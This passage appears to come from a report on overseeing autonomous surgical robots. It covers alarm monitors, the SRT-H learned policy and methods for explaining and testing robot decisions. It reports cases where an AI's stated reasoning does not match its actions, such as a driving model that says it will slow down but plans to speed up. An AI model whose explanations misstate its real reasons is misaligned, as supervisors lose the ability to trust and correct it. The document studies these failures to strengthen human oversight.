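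Laboratory tests can hide how many alarms would be false in practice, because researchers deliberately include many failures. In the test by Huang and colleagues, 80% of the runs were failures, and 306 of the wrist camera's 308 alarms were real. If only 1% of runs had failed, 28% of the detector's alarms would have been real. When the researchers trained the detector four times from different starting points, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs. At those rates, if 1% of runs failed, 17% of alarms would be real.

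The main danger of false alarms is that a surgeon who has dismissed five in a row will dismiss the sixth, which may be real. The lost time matters less. If the surgeon spends 10 seconds on each of the 495 false alarms, they add about 4 seconds to the average operation.

### Reducing false alarms

The designers can raise the alarm limit or require two monitors to agree. The table compares the results over the same 10,000 steps, using invented detection rates.

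| Design | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Higher limit: catches 80%, 1% false alarms | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Two independent monitors like the original must agree | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The higher limit misses 15 more errors, but surgeons could still act on more errors overall if they respond properly to a larger share of its alarms. For example, if they responded properly to 60% of alarms with the original limit and 95% with the higher one, they would act on 57 errors with the original limit and 76 with the higher one. Nobody knows the real percentages for surgeons supervising a robot.

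Two monitors look much better in the table, but only because the monitors there are equally good and fail independently. When Huang and colleagues required the wrist and fixed cameras to agree, the false alarms disappeared, but the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 45.6% because the fixed camera missed so many failures. With only 80 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. *RoboMonitor* caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 runs on a real robot without setting off any needless recovery, but this is also too few runs to rule out false alarms.

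The robot could also check a suspicious reading before it alerts the surgeon. It could hold still, look again from another angle and report only if the mismatch persists. This takes a few seconds and is reasonable whenever waiting is safe. If the mismatch could mean bleeding, the robot should report it immediately.

Another approach is to match the alarm to the consequences. If the tissue shifted slightly, the robot could revise its plan and show a brief note on the screen, but it would stop and sound a warning if it detected a mismatch just before a cut. The surgeon would hear fewer alarms but might overlook a note that turned out to matter.

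The surgeon should also know that an alarm is more likely to be real in a difficult patient. If 10% of steps go wrong in patients with badly inflamed gallbladders, 68% of the original monitor's alarms in those patients are real, because errors are ten times as common. A surgeon who has learned from easy operations to ignore the alarm would be making a serious mistake by ignoring it in these patients.

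### When the robot and the monitor make the same mistake

None of these remedies helps if the monitor relies on the same faulty perception as the robot. Jin and colleagues found this in their gel experiments, where the robot removed 85% of the fragments in the main test and most of the failures were incomplete cuts. The last strand of gel was a thin, transparent film that the monitor could not detect, so the check for "no strand visible" passed and the robot carried the fragment away while it was still attached.

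The equivalent case in gallbladder surgery is worse. If the robot has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it expects the clip to close across the tube, and the clip does. Every check passes and the surgeon hears nothing unusual, because the robot's expectation is almost as likely to hold for the wrong duct as for the right one.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a check reveals. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the robot has the wrong tube, and that a clip closes properly on the right tube 96% of the time and on the wrong one 90% of the time. After a successful clip, the chance of a wrong tube is

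*(0.03 × 0.90) / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8%*

The successful clip has barely changed the chance that the robot has the wrong tube. Suppose the robot does a different check before clipping, and the expected result appears 95% of the time for the right tube but 10% of the time for the wrong one. If that result appears, the chance of a wrong tube falls to about 0.3%.

Designers should therefore include expectations that would fail if the robot's most dangerous belief were wrong. For the cystic duct, the robot could predict what an X-ray of the ducts will show, then ask for one. The X-ray doesn't depend on the camera or on the network that labelled the tube. It also gives new evidence to the surgeon, who sees the same camera picture as the robot and may misread it in the same way. It takes extra time and requires injecting dye into the ducts, so the team might reserve it for patients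 in whom the camera view leaves any doubt. They would then still miss errors in cases where the view looks clear to both the robot and the surgeon but both are wrong.

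## When the robot is driven by a learned policy

Learned policies now control the most capable research robots. These policies contain no rules that an explanation could cite and no list of reasons that software could search.

The real system most similar to the gallbladder robot is driven by a learned policy. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025) reports that this system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders it had never encountered, without human intervention.

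### How SRT-H works

SRT-H consists of two networks. Every 3 seconds, the high-level network receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the operation, and produces three outputs:

- A task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube".
- A corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me".
- A correction flag, which is either true or false.

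The low-level network receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next 2 seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, adds that the robot pauses for a person to load each clip or change an instrument.

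The training data are the roughly 18,000 demonstrations in *ImitateCholec*. A surgical resident taught the steps to two research assistants without clinical training, who then recorded the demonstrations by teleoperating a da Vinci research robot. To get many recordings from each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They used a locking clip or completed the cut only in the last recording of each step.

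The assistants also staged mistakes. They began some recordings with an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to recover. During training, the flag was true for these recordings and false for the normal ones. A raised flag therefore means that the scene resembles the staged mistakes, not necessarily that something has gone wrong.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight gallbladders and corrected itself along the way. In one video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level network redirects it to one. In others, the clip applier overshoots its target or the grasper misses the gallbladder. The robot also coped with red dye imitating blood, although its training data contained nothing like it.

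Even with eight successes out of eight, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The anatomy in the training data was also easier than in many patients. A person had already dissected each gallbladder to reach the critical view of safety, and the team had excluded about 10% of the specimens because the artery branched or crossed the duct. If the team chose the test gallbladders in the same way, the robot was never tested on the layouts in which surgeons are likely to confuse the tubes.

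Kim and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system (an ablation study). One had no corrective instructions, one had no instrument cameras, one skipped a round of extra training for the high-level network, and one replaced both levels with a single network. The team compared success, duration and recovery from mistakes, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering. In this case the more capable design was also the more readable one, because the single network would have no instructions to show a surgeon.

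### What the instructions leave out

A surgeon who could see the current instruction would know what SRT-H was attempting. SRT-H also uses the instruction to guide its movement, rather than adding it later as a caption. If the screen showed "clip left tube" while the clip applier moved right, the surgeon would have good reason to stop the robot.

However, "left tube" only gives a position. *ImitateCholec* notes that the left tube is typically the cystic duct, but nothing in the instruction shows that the robot has checked this in this patient. When the clip applier moved to clip both tubes, a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me" would have shown the surgeon which way the instrument was about to go, but not that two tubes were between its jaws. The surgeon would also not be told where the clip should end up, how likely it was to close, or what would count as failure. A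 separate network that predicts images could supply some of this information.

The instructions can also be wrong. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level network chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right corrective instruction, out of 18 kinds of movement, 70% of the time. At one instruction every 3 seconds, a five-minute run has 100 instructions, so about three task instructions would be wrong. The robot can recover because a new instruction soon replaces a bad one, but a surgeon who needs 5 seconds to notice, understand and respond may still be working out the old instruction after it has been replaced.

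The pauses for loading clips would give the surgeon time to ask "Why that tube?" SRT-H has nothing to answer with.

### Ways to add a reason

Suppose a robot like SRT-H stops with its scissors open in front of the duct, and blood is visible in the camera image. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining such a robot's actions. With all of them, the explanation could be the blood, even if the robot had stopped because of glare on a clip.

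| Method | What the surgeon might receive | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the movement | "Blood covers the duct, so I should wait." | The movement may not depend on the text |
| A language model that narrates the log | "The robot stopped because of bleeding." | The log contains the stop and the image, but no reason |
| A simpler surrogate model | "Red area above 12% of the image: stop." | The surrogate may agree with the robot for a different reason |
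| A heat map | A bright patch over the blood | The patch may show attention, not influence |
| A probe of the network's internal activity | "Bleeding detected: 0.94" | The network may detect blood without using it |

### Reasoning text

Some robot policies generate a few sentences before the robot moves, then use them as input when choosing the movement. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The text seems to explain why the robot moves as it does, which SRT-H does not do, so it matters whether the text has any effect on the robot.

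Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this on a simulated robot arm with ten tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. They first gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, so its reasoning was wrong too. Then they kept the wrong instruction but replaced the robot's reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, a little over half of the drop the wrong instruction had caused, which shows that the reasoning influenced the arm's actions. But success remained 38 points below normal, whereas the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points.

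That result comes from ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so only language specifies what the robot should do. In gallbladder surgery, however, two clips on an uncut duct already suggest that a third comes next, so a policy could learn to act on the picture and rely little on its own text.

Driving research gives a reason to worry about this. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system reached its decision. They used 200 examples to compare a driving model before and after training that rewarded better driving. The planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

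They then trained a similar model to keep its scene description, justification, decision and path consistent with one another. On about 20,000 unfamiliar driving scenes, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five consistency checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for driving accuracy. The model trained for consistency had a path error about 4% larger. Another AI model judged the consistency, although people checked a sample of its judgements.

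Consistency checks are useful because they expose obvious contradictions. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A surgical robot would show this gap if it said it would clip one tube and then closed the jaws around two. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check and still compute its movement without using the text.

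Surgical systems are beginning to produce reasoning as well. *Surg-R1* (2026) describes a model trained on 320,000 examples of reasoning about surgical scenes. The model reasons from what is visible to how structures relate, and then to what the situation means. It interprets scenes but does not drive a robot. If it ran alongside SRT-H, its account of the anatomy could be a useful second opinion, but presenting that account as SRT-H's reason for moving would be misleading.

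### A language model that narrates the log

A language model can also read the robot's log and answer questions about it. This is easier to add because the robot's own software doesn't have to change.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of explaining a home-assistance robot that fetches objects, delivers messages and recommends pizzas. In the proposed design, each part of the robot has its own explainer. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read the navigation log, the explainer for asking people for help uses a model of cause and effect, and the speech explainer fills in a fixed sentence. A selector first checks whether any part has failed and, if so, passes the question to that part's explainer. Across 180 combinations of situation and question, this design identified the real cause more often, made fewer false statements and took less time than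 the alternatives, which included a single language model explaining the whole robot.

For a surgical robot, this supports sending "Why did the arm stop?" to the arm's controller before asking a language model to speculate, because a joint limit or a jammed clip applier leaves a clear trace. This advantage disappears when the question is about a choice made inside a learned policy. The decision record of a robot like SRT-H can hold the images, the instruction, the flag and the movement. A narrator could truthfully report that the flag became true at 10:43:02 and the arm moved left, but it could only guess why the flag changed.

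*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) limits such guessing by having a separate reasoning system assemble the facts from a structured knowledge base, leaving the language model mostly to phrase them. The resulting explanations were clearer and shorter, and remained accurate in meaning. This would work well for a rule-based gallbladder robot, but a learned policy provides no reasons to put in the knowledge base.

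Narrators can also get simple facts wrong. In one of the failures that *Learning to Forget* documents, the language model was asked when something last happened and retrieved an earlier occasion. A surgeon who asked when the robot last checked the second clip could be told the time of an earlier check, made before the clip slipped.

### A simpler copy of the policy

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Engineers record what the robot does in thousands of situations, then fit a readable model, often a decision tree, to the recordings. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the instrument within 5 mm of the duct?", whose answers lead to an action. The questions along the way serve as the explanation.

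Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, tried this on robot boats. Their tree used five facts, including the boat's current objective and whether it had found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours the boat was performing. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial on the Charles River in Boston. In one simulated scenario, it gave a false explanation because one of the five facts was misleading after a survey had started. The researchers suspected that the boat's software used some internal state that the tree was not given.

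The boats followed fixed rules, so they were easier to copy than a neural network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted decision trees to learned policies. Each tree had about 1,800 branching points when limited to 15 levels of questions, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. A surgeon could follow a single path of 15 questions between operations, but not while an instrument is moving, and nobody could review the whole tree in an afternoon.

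Choosing the facts is an even bigger difficulty in surgery. A learned surgical policy works from images, but a readable tree needs named facts, such as duct width or the amount of blood. If the policy stops the robot because of glare, and glare is not among the listed facts, the tree will show the stop as caused by whichever listed fact usually accompanies glare. High average accuracy may hide this error, because the tree will match the robot in all the ordinary cases.

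Engineers could avoid the mismatch by letting the tree control the robot, so that the explanation describes the real controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) did this in simulation. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the original network applied force smoothly. Such switching would be unacceptable when the robot has a clip applier around a duct.

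### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the robot's action. One advantage in surgery is that the surgeon can take in a bright patch faster than a sentence.

The easiest maps to produce show attention, a quantity that many networks compute when they combine information from different parts of an image. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the attention of robot policies fell mainly on irrelevant background. It also cites cases where the robot's movements followed a similar course even when researchers had hidden the image completely, though an attention map would still have highlighted some part of the image.

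Zhang and colleagues instead measure influence by interfering with the image. Their software blurs a random selection of regions, asks the policy for a movement, and compares it with the movement for the intact image. It repeats this many times with different selections. A region's score is

*the average of ‖a′ − a‖² over all the versions in which that region was blurred*

where *a* is the original movement and *a′* is the new one. If blurring the duct changes a planned 5 mm movement to 1 mm, that version contributes 4² = 16 to the score of every region blurred in it. Other regions also get credit when they happen to be blurred together with the duct, but averaging over many versions makes the duct stand out.

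They also calculate what share of the high-scoring area lies in parts of the picture unrelated to the task. In their experiments, this share predicted how well a policy would cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the blurring method gave more faithful maps than existing methods did. Makers could use the method before an operation to check, for example, whether a policy relies on the colour of the surgical drapes.

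A map made from 200 blurred versions, at 50 milliseconds each, would take 10 seconds unless several computers processed them in parallel. That is too slow when a clip applier is 4 seconds from the duct, but would be acceptable at a hold point.

Two studies of navigation robots show how the choice of test affects what counts as a good heat map. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), people marked the image regions that mattered for the next move, and the researchers measured how much of each heat map fell inside them. Some maps were diffuse and hard to interpret. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) also measures how specifically the highlighted regions support the action the robot chose. Agreement with people shows that a map looks sensible, but if a robot relies on glare, the faithful map highlights the glare and disagrees with the surgeon.

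In gallbladder surgery, even a faithful map can show which tube the robot relied on, but not what the robot identified it as. The map would look much the same whether the robot had correctly identified the cystic duct or was about to clip the main bile duct by mistake.

### Probing the network's internal activity

Researchers can look for that missing identification inside the network. As an image passes through, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from this list:

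*ŷ = w · z + b*

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and *ŷ* is the estimate. To build a probe for bleeding, researchers would run the policy on labelled images with and without blood, then choose *w* and *b* so that *ŷ* is close to 1 when there is blood and close to 0 when there isn't. This doesn't change the policy. The calculation is small enough for a probe to run in real time as the robot moves, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses probes to monitor a vision-language-action model while it runs.

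A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, not that the policy uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a case where probes could read the information linking the instruction to the scene with over 99% accuracy. The researchers traced the policy's failure to use this information to a later stage, where the network turns information into action. A surgeon who saw "target: cystic duct" from such a probe could be watching an arm move toward something else.

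Researchers have to change the information to find out whether it affects what the robot does. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found internal concepts, such as "slow", that were causally linked to robot movements expressing them. That is much better evidence than only reading a concept from the robot's internal activity. In gallbladder surgery, researchers could alter the activity that seems to represent "cystic duct" and see whether the robot picks a different tube.

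Images for training the probe may be hard to obtain. A probe that distinguishes the cystic duct from the main bile duct needs labelled examples of both, including confusing ones. A policy trained only on well-dissected tissue with two separate tubes may also never have learned the difference, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect.

### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

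A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the action. An explanation can be plausible, consistent and useful without being faithful, and reading it isn't enough to tell whether it is. Removing the stated cause and observing what the robot does tests this directly.

Suppose the robot's maker has 50 recorded scenes in which the robot stopped and gave bleeding as the reason. An image editor removes the blood from each scene and changes nothing else. The maker then runs the policy on the edited scenes, without moving a real arm, and counts how often it would proceed. If it would proceed in 35 of the 50, the test supports the stated reason in 70% of cases. With only 50 scenes, the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

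Some of those 35 changes may not be due to blood. Many policies include some randomness, so the robot might have proceeded on a second run even without the edit, and the edit may have altered the image in other ways. The maker should therefore run two comparisons, shown here with invented results.

| Version of the 50 scenes | Scenes in which the robot proceeds |
|---|---|
| Unedited, run again | 2 |
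| A patch of liver repainted, blood left in place | 6 |
| Blood removed | 35 |

If six scenes change after an irrelevant edit, blood probably accounts for about 29 of the 50, or 58%.

"Bleeding" may still be a correct explanation in some of the 15 scenes where the robot still stops. If a scene contained both blood and smoke, and either was enough to stop the robot, removing only the blood would change nothing. The maker can test this by removing both. If the robot then proceeds, "bleeding" was a real reason for the stop but not the only one.

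The test can also be run in reverse, by adding blood to scenes in which the robot proceeded. The red dye in the SRT-H experiments was an informal version of this. The robot carried on, which was a success, but it is also a reason to doubt any future explanation that a similar policy stopped because of red in the image.

Foutter and colleagues did something like this with cars. They used an AI model to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes, then checked whether each driving model both mentioned the hazard and responded to it. The best model did both in 7.6% of scenes and a leading existing model in 4.6%, or about five scenes against three. That difference is too small to rank the models reliably, but both scores are clearly low. In one scene, a model generated text saying it needed to slow down for a cyclist, then a plan to speed up. The edited images were unlike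 anything in the models' training data, so the scores may be worse than they would be on a real road. However, surgeons also need explanations most when the scene is unusual.

Makers should test the reasons a robot gives for going ahead even more carefully than the reasons it gives for stopping. If the robot wrongly blames a stop on bleeding, the surgeon looks for a bleed and loses a few seconds. If it says it is clipping because the liver is visible behind two separate structures, and that isn't its real reason, the surgeon may let it clip. To test that explanation, the maker could cover the liver in 50 such scenes. If the robot still clips in 40 of them, seeing the liver was not its reason in those 40 cases.

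Some causes never appear in an explanation because nobody thinks to ask about them. Yee and colleagues withheld the current opening of the instrument's jaws from their rabbit policy because, they explain, a policy given that input learns "it is closed now, so keep closing", whatever is between the jaws. A language model's explanation of the same movement would probably have been that the jaws were closing because they had reached the tissue. Removing the tissue from the image would show that this explanation was false, but finding the real cause would require changing the jaw reading.

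A policy's inputs also limit which explanations of its actions can be true. The rabbit policy received only the last 0.2 seconds of images and instrument positions, and information about the phase. It could not have acted because of something it saw a minute earlier, so no further testing is needed to know that an explanation saying so is false.

### Whether an opaque robot should operate at all

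In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue that this whole effort is misdirected. They say that machine-learning systems cannot explain themselves, and that much research on explainable AI obscures this by redefining "explain". This research offers reasons composed after the event, which may not be the actual ones. In their view, opaque systems that do cognitive work should not act autonomously where the stakes are high, but can still be useful as "orthotic assistants", which support an expert who knows their strengths and weaknesses.

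They accept neural networks for controlling movement and for the early stages of perception, because nobody needs a robot to explain how it extends its arm. They say the robot should use explicit knowledge to interpret what it perceives, make decisions and specify actions. In their demonstration, two simulated robots search an apartment for lost keys while panels show how each robot interprets requests and what it plans to do. In the gallbladder case, a network could move the clip applier, but the robot would have to choose the tube through reasoning that the surgeon can inspect. SRT-H would not meet this requirement, because a network also chooses its instructions.

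The difficulty is deciding where perception ends and interpretation begins. Identifying a pale tube under a layer of fat as the cystic duct is interpretation, and a neural network would most likely do it. A robot built as Nirenburg and colleagues recommend might therefore reason transparently from a label that nobody can explain. It would still be an improvement, because the surgeon could at least see the label as a separate claim and reject it.

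The opposing view is that tested reliability and easy correction can be enough. In Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Kim says the work shows AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". The *SRT-H* project page argues that robots will always make mistakes, so engineers should build robots that can recover from small, non-critical errors and are easy for people to guide. SRT-H accepts spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". A surgeon can give this correction without knowing why the arm was too far to the right, just as a senior surgeon can redirect a trainee's hand without discussing it first. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further. According to its subtitle, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both necessary and sufficient.

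This argument works for small, correctable mistakes, such as a grasper missing the gallbladder, which the surgeon can see and the robot can retry. But cutting the main bile duct is a serious mistake that can't be corrected, and easy correction helps only if the surgeon knows that a correction is needed. The results on eight gallbladders outside the body are promising, but showing that a robot is no worse than surgeons would take roughly 1,000 operations without an injury.

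The two sides disagree less about movement than about decisions, and designers can use that. In the rabbit experiments, an opaque policy moved the instruments, but the surgeon chose the phase of the operation. The cutting current also came on only if five conditions were met: the policy's signal exceeded a threshold, the policy requested current twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. If the current stayed off, simple software could name the condition that had blocked it, and this explanation would be faithful because that condition was the actual cause.

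A gallbladder robot could work similarly. The surgeon would mark the cystic duct on the screen, a learned policy would place the clips, and separate gates would keep the scissors from closing until three clips were in place and the surgeon had approved the cut. The robot could then explain every refusal to cut, but it could not explain why it had placed a clip 2 mm further along than the surgeon expected. None of the gates would detect that the surgeon had marked the wrong duct.

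## Testing whether explanations help surgeons intervene

A faithful explanation can still fail to protect the patient. A surgeon might read the robot's true reason for choosing which tube to clip, find it clear, and still let the robot clip the main bile duct. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to let people supervise a machine that sometimes goes wrong, with and without explanations, and count how often they stop it.

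### Liking, understanding, predicting and intervening

Researchers judge explanations by at least four outcomes, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example at the gallbladder |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of trust, usefulness or satisfaction | The surgeon rates the outline around the duct 6 out of 7 |
| Understanding the robot | Questions about what it is doing and why | The surgeon knows that the clip is further along because the duct widens |
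| Predicting the robot | Questions about what it will do next, or would do in a changed scene | The surgeon expects the robot to wait if blood hides the duct |
| Intervening correctly | Counts of stops in faulty runs and in sound ones | The surgeon stops the robot at the wrong duct and leaves it alone at the right one |

Intervening correctly matters most to the patient. A surgeon can fail to do this by missing a fault or by stopping the robot needlessly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calls the general forms of these errors "misuse" (accepting incorrect advice from a machine) and "disuse" (rejecting correct advice). A trial has to count both, because a surgeon who stopped every run would miss no faults but make many needless stops.

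So far, researchers have mostly asked surgeons what they like. Badaloni and colleagues, for instance, collected ratings in a survey. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* reviewed the full text of 96 papers on autonomous surgical assistants and excluded 41 because they reported nothing about the people using the robot. The studies it included mostly report workload, task time and comfort.

### Freezing the task to ask questions

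The usual test of understanding and prediction is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the 1980s. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't foresee, blanks the screen and asks factual questions, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. For the gallbladder robot, the questions could follow the three levels of situation awareness:

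- **Perception:** How many clips has the robot closed on the duct?
- **Comprehension:** Why is it placing the third clip here and not nearer the gallbladder?
- **Projection:** Which instrument will move next, and where to?

Asking the surgeon during the task is better than asking afterwards, when the surgeon may have forgotten the moment or may know how the run ended. It is also much better than asking whether the explanation was clear, since people can feel they have understood something when they haven't.

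The main drawback is that the questions interrupt the surgeon. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that interruptions distract people, increase stress and make failure more likely. A surgeon who has just answered three questions may also supervise differently for the next minute. If one question was how many structures enter the gallbladder, the surgeon will probably count them from then on, whether or not the robot explains anything. Because the screen is blank, the questions also partly test memory, so a surgeon who supervises well by glancing at the outline whenever it matters could still score badly.

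For these reasons, Paleja and colleagues measured awareness in one experiment and performance in another. A trial with surgeons should do the same, or at least avoid freezing the task during runs used to count how often surgeons stop the robot.

### Two experiments in Minecraft

Both experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A software-controlled teammate collected wood and stone and made tools, while the human player built a house.

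In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of play, each lasting about ten minutes. The game froze every two minutes while they answered multiple-choice questions on the three levels of awareness. They could always see the game from the teammate's viewpoint. In one episode they got no explanation of the teammate's behaviour. In another they saw a short phrase giving its current action, such as chopping birch wood, and its guess about what the human was doing. In the third they saw the decision trees behind both, with the active branches highlighted.

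| Level of awareness | Short phrase, compared with nothing | Decision tree, compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Better (*p* < 0.05) | Better (*p* < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant improvement reported | Better (*p* < 0.05) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The explanations did not improve perception for people who could already see the scene. Comprehension was also higher with the decision tree than with the short phrase. Without the later research, a designer would have concluded that surgeons should get the fullest explanation available.

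The second experiment tested whether better awareness led to better work. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built a house of 89 pieces as quickly as they could. Each built it first alone and then three times with the teammate, with a different kind of explanation each time, in random order. The researchers told them they were playing with three different teammates, although the software was the same. Half the participants saw only how the teammate chose its own actions, and half also saw how it guessed the participant's actions.

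The times from the solo builds fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. The decision tree did not make them faster than no explanation, and they were significantly slower with it than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when they saw the teammate's guesses as well as its choices.

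Experts and novices both rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one that explained nothing, even though the decision tree slowed the experts down. Among participants who saw only how the teammate chose its actions, the decision tree also raised trust. A designer who relied on these ratings, or on the freeze-and-ask results, would have chosen the wrong display for the experts.

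### Whether surgeons resemble the experts

A surgeon supervising the gallbladder robot is an expert in the operation but, at first, a novice with the robot. Similarly, the Minecraft experts knew the game well but had never worked with the teammate. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the teammate already behaved roughly as the experts expected, so they learned little from reading about it, and the reading took attention. The same may happen to a surgeon during a routine clip on a clearly visible duct.

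The result may not apply directly to surgeons. The players were building a house, so time spent reading delayed their own work, whereas a supervising surgeon's main job is to watch. The teammate was also built to cooperate well and had no planted faults. An explanation that wastes time in 99 sound runs may be very useful in the one faulty run, and an experiment that measures only building speed can't detect that. The researchers also split the players into experts and novices only after seeing the data, and the groups were small. A trial with surgeons should record their experience beforehand and score sound and faulty runs separately.

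An experiment with professionals gives some support to the worry about experts. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, do four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator. Software took over some of the tasks when it estimated that the aviator's workload was too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a takeover. Comprehension scores in the freeze-and-ask test, on a scale from 0 to 1, were lower with the panel. They were 0.57 with it and 0.70 without it when the software took over by itself, and 0.82 with it and 0.85 without it when the software only suggested taking over.

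The panel's explanations covered the software's timing and not the flying tasks, so this is weak evidence against explaining a surgical robot's choice of duct. The more useful result for the robot is that pilots understood more when they made the decision to hand over a task. That favours hold points, though part of the difference may be trivial, because one of the questions was which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember that more easily if they automated the tasks themselves.

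### People who take advice from a machine

Military researchers have tested explanations more often than surgical researchers have, usually by giving an operator a computer-generated plan and seeing whether the operator accepts it. The task resembles a hold point, where the surgeon accepts or refuses the robot's next action. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked participants to command a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first and a second plan, with one of three levels of explanation. Outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the first plan wrong in three of every eight missions. As the level of explanation rose, participants performed better and trusted the software more, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

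A later experiment of the same type shows where such gains can come from. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with software that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. The display always showed how heavily the software weighted fuel, speed and the risk of discovery, and in half the missions it also showed the calculations. If the software had overlooked the effect of rain, for example, its graph lacked the rain symbol, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

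With the fuller display, people accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%. They rejected 73% of the wrong ones, about the same as the 72% before. They also decided about a second faster and trusted the software more. Nearly all the improvement in how they used the advice came from rejecting fewer correct recommendations. If surgeons responded to the gallbladder robot in the same way, there would be fewer needless stops and about as many injuries.

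The same experiment tested statements of confidence by also showing half the participants whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60%. The statements made no overall difference to how well participants told good advice from bad. But participants rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the software was somewhat confident, and only 64% when it was highly confident. Surgeons would likewise be less likely to overrule a robot that had mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct if it reported a confidence of 0.97.

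Explanations typically make people's use of advice more accurate, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, but some experiments found no benefit. In one by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with fuller explanations rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from the right advice. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* reports that, in an experiment with a simulated swarm of drones, trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its explanations made them reject more of its errors.

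The experiments may differ in how reliable people believed the machine to be. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants knew the software's reliability before each block of missions. Fuller explanations helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, perhaps because they no longer checked closely when they knew the software was reliable. A robot fit for surgery would have to be highly reliable, so surgery is closer to the condition in which fuller explanations did not help.

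van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call the underlying problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. They reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally beneficial effect of explanations, especially where people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it with the power to direct it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. More than half the experiments were military, and none was surgical.

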